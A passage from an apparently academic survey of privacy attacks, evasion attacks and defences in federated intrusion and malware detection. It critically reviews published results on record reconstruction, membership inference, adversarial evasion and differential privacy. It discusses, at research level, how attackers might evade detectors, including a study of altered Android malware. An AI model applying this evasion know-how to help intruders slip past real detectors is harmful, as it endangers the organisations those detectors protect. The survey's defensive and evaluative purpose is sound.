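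The search for individual records was less successful. Zhang and Ye used six measures of similarity and looked for originals on which the measures agreed. For Netflix, only 5 of the 1,450 originals had a matching synthetic record on both cosine similarity and mean squared error. Adding a third measure left 4, and using all six left none.

They then loosened the test. For each synthetic record, they took the most similar 5% of originals on each of four measures (about 72 records per measure) and kept the originals that appeared on all four lists. This linked 476 of the 500 synthetic Netflix records and 459 of the 500 synthetic YouTube records to between one and three originals each. Zhang and Ye conclude that the attack can extract original records from the private dataset.

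The looser test does not support that conclusion. Some originals always rank in the top 5%, however little they resemble the synthetic record, so a short list of candidates does not show how close the best one is. The researchers also chose the 5% threshold after looking at results on this dataset. Running the same test on real Netflix records not used in training would have been a useful control. If those also matched one to three originals, the matches would show only that Netflix records resemble one another. A real attacker could not run the test, because it requires the private records.

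The attack was noticeable here, unlike on UNSW-NB15. The global model's accuracy dropped suddenly when the attacker joined, because the attacker's first synthetic records were crude. It then stabilised as the records improved.

### Testing whether a record was used in training

In membership inference, an attacker who has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. *SoK* (Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a new record from the same source. The attacker must say which it is, and random guessing is right half the time. Most attacks calculate a score and classify the record as a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The score may be the model's confidence in the correct label, because training raises that confidence for the records it uses.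 Confidence alone can mislead, since it may be just as high for an easy record the model wasn't trained on.

On a network, a successful test could link an incident to an organisation. Someone who obtained anonymised records of an attack could check whether a member of the federation had trained on them. An intruder with logs of its own attack could test whether anyone had recorded it. On phones, an attacker could compute a record from an app's public manifest, without having to steal one, and test whether some phone in the federation has that app.

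A participant would normally learn only that someone had the record. Bai and colleagues call this record-level inference and distinguish it from source-level inference, which identifies the owner. Source-level inference is difficult for participants because they see only the combined model. However, the record's label can identify its owner if each participant holds different classes, as in the first tests by Jin and colleagues, and the owner is obvious if the federation has only two participants.

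Participants can also make the test more sensitive. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2019), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, developed an attack in which a participant changes its local model to raise the error $L$ on the record $x$ that it wants to test:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{\partial L(x,\theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

This is ordinary training with the sign reversed, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attacker sends the result to the server, and the global model becomes slightly worse at classifying $x$. If another participant has $x$, its next round of training sharply lowers the error on $x$. Otherwise, the error tends to stay high. The method may work less well on network traffic, where a flooding attack can produce thousands of nearly identical packets. Training on any of them would lower the error on the others, so the attacker might learn that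 another participant had seen that kind of flood, but not that it had a particular packet.

Recent evidence suggests that membership inference is generally weak on tabular data. Pêra and colleagues tested several attacks on a range of datasets. The attacks did only marginally better than random guessing, even against overfitted models, which fit their training data too closely and are usually the easiest targets. However, attacks that performed poorly overall still exposed a large share of the records with a unique combination of values. On a network, these might be the few records of an unusual intrusion. The federated part of the study considered an outsider who sees only the finished global model. A participant also sees every earlier version, so its attacks may work better.

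Tests on security data are scarce. *Privacy Benchmarking of Intrusion Detection Systems* argues that evaluations of these systems are inconsistent and often inadequate, particularly on resistance to privacy attacks, and adds privacy tests to an evaluation tool called FREIDA. The most direct test of a participant attacking a federated intrusion detector is *FL-TIA* (Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, 2023), which repeated membership inference over successive rounds to find out when a record entered the training data. This could reveal when an organisation was attacked, whether attacks follow a pattern and how quickly the organisation responds.

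The researchers used NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset, and 5G-NIDD, which contains traffic from a 5G network, and divided the data among 50 participants. Their attacker trained a GAN on 1,000 real records, which it might have stolen from a poorly protected device, and used the GAN to generate synthetic records. It trained imitations of the detector on these and included some of the synthetic records in the federated training. The attacker could then compare how a model responds to records that were and were not in its training data.

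On NSL-KDD, this attack classified 79.68% of test records correctly as members or non-members. The reported precision (64.97%) and recall (88.07%) imply that only about a third of the test records were members, so always answering "non-member" would have been right about 66% of the time. When the attacker had to recognise that records were absent in one round and present in a later one, its average success rate was 67.48%, compared with 50% for guessing.

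The attacker in this timing test used synthetic records that it had itself added to the training data. The test shows that a record's use in training can leave a trace in a federated intrusion detector, but not that a participant can find another organisation's real records. The attacker also had to retrain its attack after each round, because the attack became less accurate as the global model changed.

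Sandeepa and colleagues also estimated the proportion of attack traffic in the data used to train a local model by comparing the model's predictions with those of models trained on known proportions. The estimates were close, especially for small datasets, but the method requires access to another participant's local model. An eavesdropper might intercept that model, but an ordinary participant in a large federation receives only the average of the local models.

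### Inferring a missing value

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a record and tries to work out the rest. For network traffic, the missing value could be the service a machine was using, and for a phone it could be the owner's location. The attacker can use membership inference to find it, by filling in each possible value and choosing the version that looks most like a training record.

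Gomes, Mendes and Vilela (2025), in *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, tested attribute inference on a model that predicts whether an Android user will grant an app a permission, not on malware detection. The data contain about 65,000 such decisions by 93 users. The attacker tried to infer facts such as whether the user was at home and whether the app was for communication.

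Their attacker is a malicious server that alters the parameters around one neuron so that the sign of the neuron's gradient depends on the missing value. The server does not need access to individual updates. In principle, a participant could look for the same signal in the change between two global models. However, a participant cannot replace the global model and would have to influence it through its own share of the average.

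Gomes and colleagues scored the attack by how well it separated an attribute's two possible values while limiting the rate of false alarms. A score of 50% was no better than guessing. For a dataset of celebrity faces, the scores for training records were around 80% or higher, and some exceeded 90%. For the phone data, only a few attributes had scores above 70%, and the score was around 50% for whether the requesting app was on screen.

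The attack also did nearly as well on phone records outside the training data. It was significantly better on training records for only one attribute, whether the request came at a weekend, and even there the difference was small. Most of what it inferred therefore came from general patterns in how people use their phones, such as a link between the time of day and being at home. An attacker could use those patterns against people who had never joined the federation.

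## Whether leaked updates help attackers evade detection

Chen and colleagues argue in four steps that leaks from federated intrusion detection are a security problem as well as a privacy problem, because they may help attackers evade the detector.

1. An update gives an attacker some of a participant's records, or a copy of its model.
2. From these the attacker learns what passes as benign, or where the detector draws the line between benign and malicious.
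3. The attacker alters malicious traffic or software until it falls on the benign side of that line.
4. The detector misses the attack.

The leak does harm only if every step holds and the attacker could not have done as well without it. There is good evidence that detectors misclassify altered records, but much weaker evidence that an attacker needs a leak to produce such records or that the attacks they describe would still work.

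### Tests on recovered records

Chen and colleagues recovered 100 malicious records for each test, each from the gradient of a single record on an untrained network. They then used standard methods to shift each record's features, within a set limit, towards what the detector classifies as benign. Their targets were the trained federated network and Kitsune, an anomaly detector they trained separately, and they had white-box access to both. Like Rey and colleagues' detector, Kitsune scores each record by its rebuilding error and raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold.

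The table shows how projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that generally worked best, performed when no defence was used. The limits in the last column are the largest change allowed to any feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Altered records the network classified correctly | Kitsune's alarm threshold | Average score before any change | Altered records Kitsune caught, at limits of 0.04 / 0.16 / 0.31 |
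|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 25% / 16% / 0% |
| Mirai | 0% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 90% / 4% / 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 100% / 100% / 91% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The network failed completely on all four datasets. Kitsune remained effective on CIC-IDS2017 and largely failed on the other three, but two of those failures are weak evidence that the leak helps attackers evade detection. On KDD99 and UNSW-NB15, the average recovered record scored below the alarm threshold before it was altered. The smallest alterations on KDD99 left the average score at 0.27, and Kitsune caught only 25% of those records, so it was probably missing about three quarters of them before the alterations. The recovered records closely resembled the originals, which suggests Kitsune would have missed the original attacks too.

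Mirai is the only dataset on which altering the records clearly defeated Kitsune. The average score was above the threshold before the records were altered, and detection fell from 90% to 4% as the limit on changes rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Even this result assumes that the attacker knows Kitsune's parameters, and federated updates don't reveal those because Kitsune is separate from the federated model.

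The network's results on CIC-IDS2017 have a similar problem. One of the other methods alters a record only if the network does not already classify it as benign, and its average change on this dataset rounded to 0.00. Chen and colleagues explain that the network already classified the recovered malicious records as benign. This is odd for such an accurate detector, and small recovery errors may have caused the misclassification. The paper does not report how the network classified the recovered records before they were altered, so the effect of the alterations is unclear.

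In a separate test, the researchers trained a generator on 100 recovered benign records and used it to produce 100 new ones from random numbers. Without a defence, the new records generally passed Kitsune, and on KDD99 they mostly still did when the gradients came from batches of five or ten. Chen and colleagues count this as evasion by malicious traffic. But the generator learned only to imitate benign records, and the test did not require its output to contain an attack, so the detector may have been right to pass them.

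### Whether public traffic would do as well

The tests of altered malicious records required malicious records and the detector's parameters. An attacker can record its own malicious traffic, and the attacker in this threat model is the server, which already has the parameters because it computes the global model. The leak therefore gave the attacker nothing it lacked. All four datasets are also public, but Chen and colleagues did not repeat the tests with downloaded records in place of recovered ones.

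A leak would be more useful for learning what is normal on a particular network. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) makes the general point that attacks which avoid querying the target need a substitute detector or a model of benign traffic, either of which requires data representative of the victim's environment. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises many studies for assuming that attackers have the training data or a good substitute, which they often lack in practice. Attackers could get such data by recovering records from leaked updates.

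Public data can be a poor replacement because traffic changes, as it did for Netflix and YouTube in the experiment by Zhang and Ye. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) reports that evasion attacks developed on a substitute model work much less well on the real model when the two models' training data have different class proportions. Label proportions are among the easier things to recover from an update, even after many local training steps, so an outsider who intercepted an update might use them to build a better substitute without recovering any training records.

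An attack designed against one model often works against another, a property called transferability. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), this holds even when the two models were trained on different datasets. The survey adds that attackers usually find it hard to make the second model give a specific wrong answer, but not when there are only two classes. If a detector sorts traffic into benign and malicious, the only way it can misclassify a malicious record is to label it benign, which is what the attacker wants.

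Li, Gao and Wang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, measured how much training data a substitute model needs. They divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training photographs among 100 participants and trained a substitute on the data of a few. They counted how often images that fooled the substitute also fooled the federated model, using only images that both had classified correctly before they were altered. The rate was 70% with data from five participants and 80% with data from seven. Five participants held 2,500 images, far more than the handful of records that an attack on a large batch might recover. Rather than relying on leaked updates, an attacker could more easily get that much data by joining the federation under several identities or by using its own traffic.

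Nobody appears to have tested whether the same attacker, with the same malicious traffic, evades intrusion detection better using leaked benign records than using public ones. That comparison would settle whether the leak helps evasion, which is so far only assumed.

### Altered rows and real traffic

An attacker sends packets, which a detector processes as a row of features. Researchers call changes to the row feature-space changes, and changes to the actual traffic or program problem-space changes. Chen and colleagues report only feature-space results and describe generating practical traffic as beyond the scope of their work.

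The difference matters because the features depend on each other. Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, and therefore a mean of 500 bytes per packet. If an attack on the detector changes the mean to 800 but not the other two values, no flow can match the new record. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses this kind of dependence, between packet counts and bytes per packet, to explain why unrestricted changes can produce records that no real flow could generate.

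Limiting the size of each change does not prevent this, because a change that is small in the scaled features can be very large in the original units. In the KDD99 example from Chen and colleagues, the scaled number of bytes sent is 0.000201, and adding 0.16 would make it almost 800 times as large. The table also represents protocols as numbers, with one at 0.50 and another at 1.00, and shifting either by 0.16 gives a value that matches no protocol.

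In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured how often such impossible records occur. They altered malicious records from NSL-KDD with seven standard methods and checked the results against basic rules. For example, a record can have only one protocol, a TCP connection must use a service that runs over TCP, and yes-or-no features must be 0 or 1. Up to 80.3% of the altered records broke the rules. Removing these records reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%.

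PGD reduced the federated network's accuracy to 0% everywhere, but Grini and colleagues consider it one of the least suitable methods for traffic because it changes every feature. They also found that simple fully connected networks yielded more valid altered records than more complex networks did. Chen and colleagues used a simple fully connected network, so some of their altered records may have been valid, but they do not report checking.

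Altered records that satisfy the rules may still not correspond to real traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports tests on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 that enforced eight exact relationships between features, but notes that some altered flows might still match no real packet sequence. The attacker controls only its own packets, while some features, such as bytes per second, also depend on how the victim's machine responds. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) altered records from the same dataset and N-BaIoT without such restrictions, and treated the results as evidence of a weakness in the model, without claiming that every altered record could be real traffic. The results in *FedDef* support the same limited conclusion.

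Feature-space tests can still be informative about real attacks, though apparently more for traffic than for malware. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on unrealistic altered examples and then tested them on realistic ones. This protected a botnet detector effectively, because the unrealistic and realistic changes shifted records in similar directions, but it gave a malware detector little or no protection. The realistic botnet examples were also feature changes, made to obey domain rules, rather than captured traffic.

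Realistic examples also take longer to produce. On average, a realistic botnet example took 0.95 seconds, about eight times as long as an unrealistic one. A realistic malware example took 45.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one. The extra time would slow down a researcher who needs thousands of examples but would hardly matter to an attacker who needs only one.

### Whether altered malware still works

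To evade malware detection, the attacker needs a program that still runs and does its harm. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) explains why producing one is harder than changing a row of data. There is no general way to turn a list of features back into a program, and changing one feature of a working program often alters others.

Researchers have nonetheless claimed for years that they can evade malware detectors. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) reports producing an evasive variant of an Android malware sample in under two minutes on average, and concludes that producing such variants automatically at scale is a realistic threat.

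*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) re-tested that approach and two others by running each original app and its altered version on a real phone and comparing their behavior. Earlier studies had often checked only that an altered app installed and started. The 2019 approach's original code produced only four altered apps out of 100 for one detector and none for another, and none of the four behaved as intended. After one repair to the code, none of 50 apps behaved as intended, and after a second repair 32 of 50 did, according to the paper's table (the text gives 38). With the other two approaches, 8 of 50 and 28 of 50 apps behaved as intended.

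Many published success rates for evasive malware are therefore too high, but evasion is possible. The researchers' approach kept 46 of 50 apps working. Allowing for broken apps, they estimated that it evaded four research detectors 78% to 92% of the time, with at most 40 queries to the detector. It also reduced the average share of commercial scanners that flagged the apps from 27% to 13%, although a control that barely changed the apps lowered it to 22%.

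This makes the last two steps of the argument credible for Android malware, but it weakens the case that attackers need a leak. The attack on the commercial scanners used neither their training records nor their parameters. An attacker who knew the model changed 8.6 components of each app on average, compared with more than 300 for one who could only query the detector. The comparison is rough because the two settings allowed different amounts of change, but it suggests that white-box access makes evasion easier without being essential.

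### The detector every participant holds

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) argues that defences against white-box evasion matter more in federated learning than for a model that stays in a data centre, because participants receive the global model. A criminal group that joined a federation of companies could look for inputs the shared detector misses and use them against the other members. The group would not have to invert a gradient or manipulate the training, so nothing unusual would reach the server.

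*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks by insiders and outsiders in a simulation with 40 participants. The insider used its model to alter its own data, and the researchers tested the altered data on the other participants' models. The outsider used a separate model trained in the same federated way from a different random start. The table gives the accuracy of the victims' models.

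| Data | Training | Unaltered data | Altered by an insider | Altered by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | One shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| | Each participant alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| | Personalised models | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CelebA faces | One shared model | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| | Each participant alone | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| | Personalised models | 81% | 13% | 26% |
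| Fake News articles | One shared model | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| | Each participant alone | 79% | 23% | 48% |
| | Personalised models | 76% | 26% | 48% |

Insiders defeated the shared model every time. The outsiders' results give some idea of what an attacker can do with similar data but without the shared model, because an outsider who can train such a close imitation must have very similar data. On the photographs, this outsider did almost as well as the insider. On the news articles, where the model was a fully connected network like many traffic detectors, the outsider's attack reduced the victims' accuracy to 25%. None of the data concerned security, and the alterations were again made in feature space.

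Personalised models, which participants train together but adapt to their own data, were somewhat less accurate on the photographs but resisted insiders better. However, differences between participants' models do not always protect against insiders. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, studied a system in which each participant keeps its own version of the model, close to the global one. An attacker who altered images using only its own version reduced the accuracy of the victims' versions to below 1%, even when participants held very different mixtures of classes.

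Their theorem connects the success of such attacks to the similarity of the participants' data. Let $L_A$ and $L_V$ be the errors that the attacker's and the victim's models make on the same altered input, $w_A$ and $w_V$ the models' parameters, and $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ the shares of class $c$ in their data. The argument then runs

$$|L_A - L_V| \;\le\; \iota\,\lVert w_A - w_V\rVert \;\le\; K \sum_{c} |p_A(c) - p_V(c)|$$

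where $\iota$ and $K$ are constants for a given training round. Both models start the round from the same global model, and they drift apart only as far as their data differ. (The paper prints the last sum without absolute values, in which case it would always be zero.) If two companies see the same mix of attacks, an input that fools one company's model should therefore fool the other's.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not show that companies with different data are safe from each other. Its derivation also assumes that records of the same class are interchangeable between participants, which is plausible for floods from the same botnet but not for the benign traffic of a hospital and a bank.

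Ongun and colleagues, who ran CELEST on two university networks, believe that a federated detector is harder to evade than one trained by a single organisation, because the attacker's traffic must look normal to all the participants. This seems right for an attacker who wants to attack every participant. It may not hold for an attack on a single company, because a shared detector has to accept whatever is normal for any member, including behaviour that would stand out on that company's own network.

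Li and colleagues offer some experimental evidence that federated training helps models resist evasion. They trained image models with federated and with central training, stopping at the same accuracy, then attacked both with full knowledge of their parameters. On ImageNet200, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the federated model kept 13.42% accuracy and the central one 3.68%. A detector with even the higher of these accuracies under attack would still be of little use.

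### What hiding a local model achieves

Several defences hide each participant's local model from the server and other participants. This protects the participant's records from attacks that need an individual update, and also conceals weaknesses specific to that participant. For example, a company that has never recorded a port scan will probably train a local model that misses port scans, and anyone who could read that model would learn which attacks the company has little experience with.

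How much this matters for evasion depends on which model the company uses to detect attacks. If it uses the global model, other participants' records may have filled the gap, and hiding the local model doesn't stop members from searching the global model for blind spots, since they can all inspect it. If the company uses a personalised model and keeps it private, members have only an approximation of the detector they want to evade. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this can help, but Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the models must differ considerably.

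A federation would have to hide the global model from the people whose machines run it to deny them white-box access. Li and colleagues note that commercial systems do this to some extent. Google's keyboard, which learns to predict words by federated learning, packages the training inside an app, so a user would have to break into the app or its communications to read the model. A criminal group with enough time and skill might be able to do this.

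*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) proposes a stronger barrier called Pelta. It keeps the calculations closest to the input in a protected area of the device's processor that even the device's owner cannot read. Without access to those calculations, an attacker cannot compute how to change an input to mislead the model. Pelta covers only part of the model because the protected memory may be as small as 30 megabytes, while the image models it is meant for often exceed 500 megabytes.

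Many intrusion detectors would fit entirely in the available memory. At the usual four bytes per parameter, Chen and colleagues' KDD99 network takes up about 66 kilobytes. But every participant would need suitable hardware, and the design assumes that nobody can extract secrets from that hardware, for example by measuring its timing or power use.

Queyrut and colleagues also state that Pelta does not protect against black-box attacks, which use only a model's outputs. A participant must be able to run the detector on its own traffic, so it can test as many records as it likes and see which ones pass. Most networks would notice an outsider sending that many test records.

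## Defences that alter the data or the update

Participants cannot hide the global model from one another, but they can control what they send. Some defences add random noise to the update, which can provide a mathematical guarantee that holds against any attack. Others remove parts of the update or train on disguised records, and the evidence that they work comes mostly from tests against particular attacks.

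### The promise of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by a single record, $A$ the training algorithm, including its random noise, and $E$ any set of possible results. The algorithm is differentially private if, for every such pair and every $E$,

$$P(A(D) \in E) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in E) + \delta$$

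The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, typically less than one divided by the number of records.

If an attacker initially thinks a record is equally likely to be in the training data or not, a privacy budget of 0.1 means that no analysis of the result can make the attacker more than 52.5% sure either way, ignoring $\delta$. The limit is 73% for a budget of 1, 95% for 3 and 99.97% for 8. A budget of 8 therefore guarantees very little, although it may still stop a particular attack in practice.

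### Clipping and noise, step by step

The usual method clips each record's gradient and then adds noise to the sum. Menssouri and Amhoud (2026), in *PrivFly*, describe both operations. In simpler notation, they are

$$v_i = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) g_i, \qquad u = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_B + r}{B}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$, $v_i$ the same gradient after clipping, $C$ the greatest length allowed, $B$ the batch size and $u$ the gradient that the participant uses. The noise $r$ is a separate random number for each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is a setting called the noise multiplier.

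For example, a model with two parameters might train on a batch of four records. Three are routine connections, each with the gradient (0.3, 0.4), and the fourth is a rare attack with the gradient (−3, 4). Both $C$ and $\sigma$ are 1.

1. The participant measures each gradient's length, which is 0.5 for the routine connections and 5 for the attack.
2. It shortens the attack's gradient to length 1, giving (−0.6, 0.8), and leaves the others alone.
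3. It adds up the four gradients and gets (0.3, 2.0).
4. It draws two random numbers, say 0.5 and −0.8, and adds them to get (0.8, 1.2).
5. It divides by four and uses (0.2, 0.3) as the gradient for this batch.

Without the defence, the average would have been (−0.525, 1.3). Clipping alone reversed the direction of the first parameter's change, because it removed most of the attack's influence. Larger batches reduce the damage from noise. With four records, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.25, and with 1,000 it would be 0.001.

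Clipping alone does not stop the division method, because it scales all of a record's gradients by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Noise stops it by changing the ratio. In the earlier example, the flow (0.2, 0.8) had a bias gradient of 0.5 and weight gradients of 0.1 and 0.4. If noise turns these into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the division gives (0.5, 0.5). The server could try to average out the noise over many neurons, but the guarantee still holds because it covers the whole update. Clipping is also needed, because the amount of noise required depends on the limit it sets on each record's influence.

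Each noisy batch uses part of the privacy budget. Adding up the amounts for all the batches gives a valid upper bound on the total leak but usually overstates it, so software such as Opacus, a library for private training, calculates a tighter bound.

*Differential Privacy* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025) tested this method against gradient inversion on images of handwritten digits. The attack recovered a recognisable digit when no noise was added, but only random noise when the privacy budget was 8. In separate tests on food photographs, the same budget lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4% for one pretrained network and from 97.2% to 96.4% for a stronger one.

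Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested PDP-SGD, a variant that its inventors present as differentially private. It improved accuracy slightly, but the attack recovered the digit as well as it did with no defence. They find this surprising given the variant's formal guarantee, but the version they tested replaces the random noise with a fixed penalty added to the model's error. The penalty adds no randomness, so it cannot provide the guarantee by itself.

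### One record or a whole participant

The definition above protects single records but does not hide what many of a participant's records have in common, because the privacy budget grows with the number of records in the group. If one record has a budget of 0.1, a group of 1,000 has a budget of 100, which gives practically no protection. A company hit by a flood of near-identical packets could therefore hide any one packet but not the flood itself, which is what it would want to keep secret.

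To hide the flood, the guarantee must cover everything the company contributes. $D$ and $D'$ then differ by all of one participant's data, and the participant or the server clips the whole update instead of each record's gradient. The noise must be large enough to mask a whole update, and it averages out over participants instead of records. This can work for a federation of a million phones, but in a federation of ten companies, each supplies a tenth of the global model, and noise that hides any one company's contribution will also obscure much of what the others have learned.

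The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it once, after combining the updates, the noise protects every participant from the others and from anyone who obtains the global model. It doesn't protect them from an honest-but-curious server, which receives every update without noise. Participants can protect themselves from the server by adding noise before they send their updates, which Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues describe as the usual arrangement in federated learning.

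If each participant adds noise to hide its entire update from the server, the average update is much noisier than if a trusted server added the noise. Suppose 100 participants each add noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the average of their updates then has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a trusted server added the same noise once to the sum, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of 0.01.

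### The cost for rare attacks

A model that hardly depends on any one record cannot learn much from an attack that appears in only a few records. Thousands of records of a common attack push the parameters in the same direction, so their combined effect stands out from the added noise, but the effect of five records of a rare attack may not.

Studies of intrusion detection have found that adding noise during training makes rare attacks harder to detect. In *Federated Intrusion Detection for IoT with Heterogeneous Cohort Privacy* (2021), federated detectors trained with noise had only trivial performance on the rarest classes, such as Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server with very slow requests. Menssouri and Amhoud trained a detector centrally on traffic from a small drone. Without noise, it did well at identifying the rarest attack, in which an intruder sends commands to the drone,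 although this made up only 0.05% of the data. With noise at a privacy budget of 11.17, the detector was still 97% accurate overall but missed all four examples of that attack in the test data.

In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) divided UNSW-NB15 evenly among ten participants and compared several privacy budgets. The worst-to-best ratio in the table is the lowest detection rate for any attack class divided by the highest.

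| Budget | F1 score | Worst-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.954 | 0.750 |
| 3 | not reported | 0.516 |
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.205 |

At a budget of 1, the detector found 52.5% of Shellcode attacks and 20% of Worms. There were only five Worms records, so the 20% figure and the ratio of 0.205 both depend on a single detection. The Shellcode figure is better evidence because it is based on 80 records. Detection of both classes recovered at a budget of 3, where the detector found 80% to 100% of Worms. To protect against poisoning, the server combined updates by taking the median of each parameter. This may itself suppress unusual updates, so plain averaging might give different results.

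Adding noise to an existing detector without adjusting its training settings can make private training look impossible when it is not. When Tory and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.05, the F1 score at a privacy budget of 1 fell to 0.007. The score rose to 0.738 when they lowered the learning rate as the noise increased.

Menssouri and Amhoud restored detection of the drone attack by creating synthetic examples before the noisy training, which raised the number of examples from 10 to 500. Together with a round of pretraining, this increased the average F1 score across classes from 73% to as much as 99%. But the privacy loss is greater than the stated budget. One of their two methods creates each synthetic record by blending two real ones, so each of the ten real records influences about a hundred rows on average, while the budget covers only one row. The pretraining also used the records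 without noise. In a federation, calculating the budget correctly would remove much of the apparent gain.

This conflict is hard to avoid when only one company has seen an attack. The other participants can learn to detect it only if that company's records noticeably change the global model, and a strict participant-level guarantee prevents that.

### Pruning, Soteria and InstaHide

Other defences try to damage the information an attacker needs while preserving what is needed for training. They generally reduce accuracy less than strong noise does, but they do not provide its privacy guarantee.

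With gradient pruning, a participant sends only the largest numbers in the gradient and sets the rest to zero. Chen and colleagues zeroed 99% of the numbers in their tests. The division method can still work for any neuron whose bias gradient survives pruning, but it recovers only the features whose weight gradients also survive.

Soteria protects one fully connected layer and alters only that layer's gradient. It computes a small change to the layer's inputs that would make the recovered record as different as possible from the original, then adjusts the gradient accordingly.

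InstaHide disguises the records themselves. Each participant mixes its records together, randomly flips the signs of some values, and trains on the result.

Chen and colleagues compared these defences with their own, FedDef, on the four intrusion datasets described earlier. The noise baseline, which they call differential privacy, adds random numbers with a variance of 0.1.

| Defence | Detector accuracy: KDD99 / Mirai / CIC-IDS2017 / UNSW-NB15 | Labels recovered before training, same order |
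|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% / 92.3% / 98.2% / 74.6% | 100% / 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Soteria | 99.4% / 92.3% / 97.8% / 74.3% | 100% / 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Pruning | 98.9% / 92.2% / 97.0% / 71.0% | 100% / 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Fixed noise | 98.5% / 92.2% / 97.1% / 70.5% | 99% / 100% / 100% / 100% |
| InstaHide | 95.0% / 92.0% / 96.4% / 68.9% | 37% / 52% / 53% / 26% |
| FedDef | 98.7% / 92.2% / 97.1% / 72.0% | 1% / 97% / 92% / 6% |

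Soteria barely reduced accuracy but gave almost no protection. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because it was designed for image networks and changes only one layer. InstaHide hid labels better than the other existing defences but generally reduced accuracy the most.

### How FedDef creates substitute records

FedDef replaces each training record with a substitute. The substitute should be far from the original but produce nearly the same gradient, so that the model learns what it would have learned anyway while an attacker recovers the wrong record. For an original record $x$ with label $y$, the participant searches for a substitute $x'$ and label $y'$ that minimise

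$$\text{ReLU}\big(d - \lVert x' - x \rVert\big) \;+\; \big|y'_{\min} - y'_c\big| \;+\; \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(\lVert g' - g \rVert - t\big)$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the original and the substitute, and $c$ is the true class. (Chen and colleagues use $\delta$ for $d$ and $\varepsilon$ for $t$, but these have nothing to do with the privacy budget.)

The distance term is positive while the substitute is closer to the original than $d$, and zero otherwise. It does not reward distances beyond $d$, because an attacker would move any value outside the range 0 to 1 back into it.

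The label term is zero when the true class has the smallest value in the substitute label. Suppose the classes are benign, flood and scan, and the record is a scan. Its real label is (0, 0, 1), and a substitute might be (0.6, 0.5, 0.1). An attacker who picks the largest value would conclude that the record is benign.

The gradient term penalises any difference between the two gradients beyond the tolerance $t$. A larger $\alpha$ gives this term more weight, which favours accuracy over privacy. Chen and colleagues recommend $d = 1$, $t = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$.

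The participant starts from random numbers and takes 40 search steps with these settings, using the current model. It stops early if the substitute's gradient is close to zero. It repeats the search for every local update, so the same record gets different substitutes over time.

For a single record, the distance and gradient terms conflict. In the first layer, the ratio of the gradients is the record itself, so a substitute with exactly the same gradient would have to be the original, unless the gradient was zero. The proofs for FedDef have the same difficulty. The privacy theorem gives a minimum distance between the substitute and the original:

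$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{2\big(\lVert \Delta W \rVert - \lVert \Delta b \rVert\big)}{2M + \lVert \Delta b \rVert}$$

where $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ are the differences between the substitute and original gradients for the first layer's weights and biases, and $M$ is an upper limit on the length of the bias gradient. If the gradients match, the minimum distance is zero. But the proof that training still works assumes that the gradients differ by no more than $t$, which is zero in the recommended setting. The better the conditions for one theorem, the less the other one promises.

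A large batch leaves more freedom to alter the data, because many sets of records can produce the same average gradient. It also makes the records harder to recover even with no defence.

### FedDef's results

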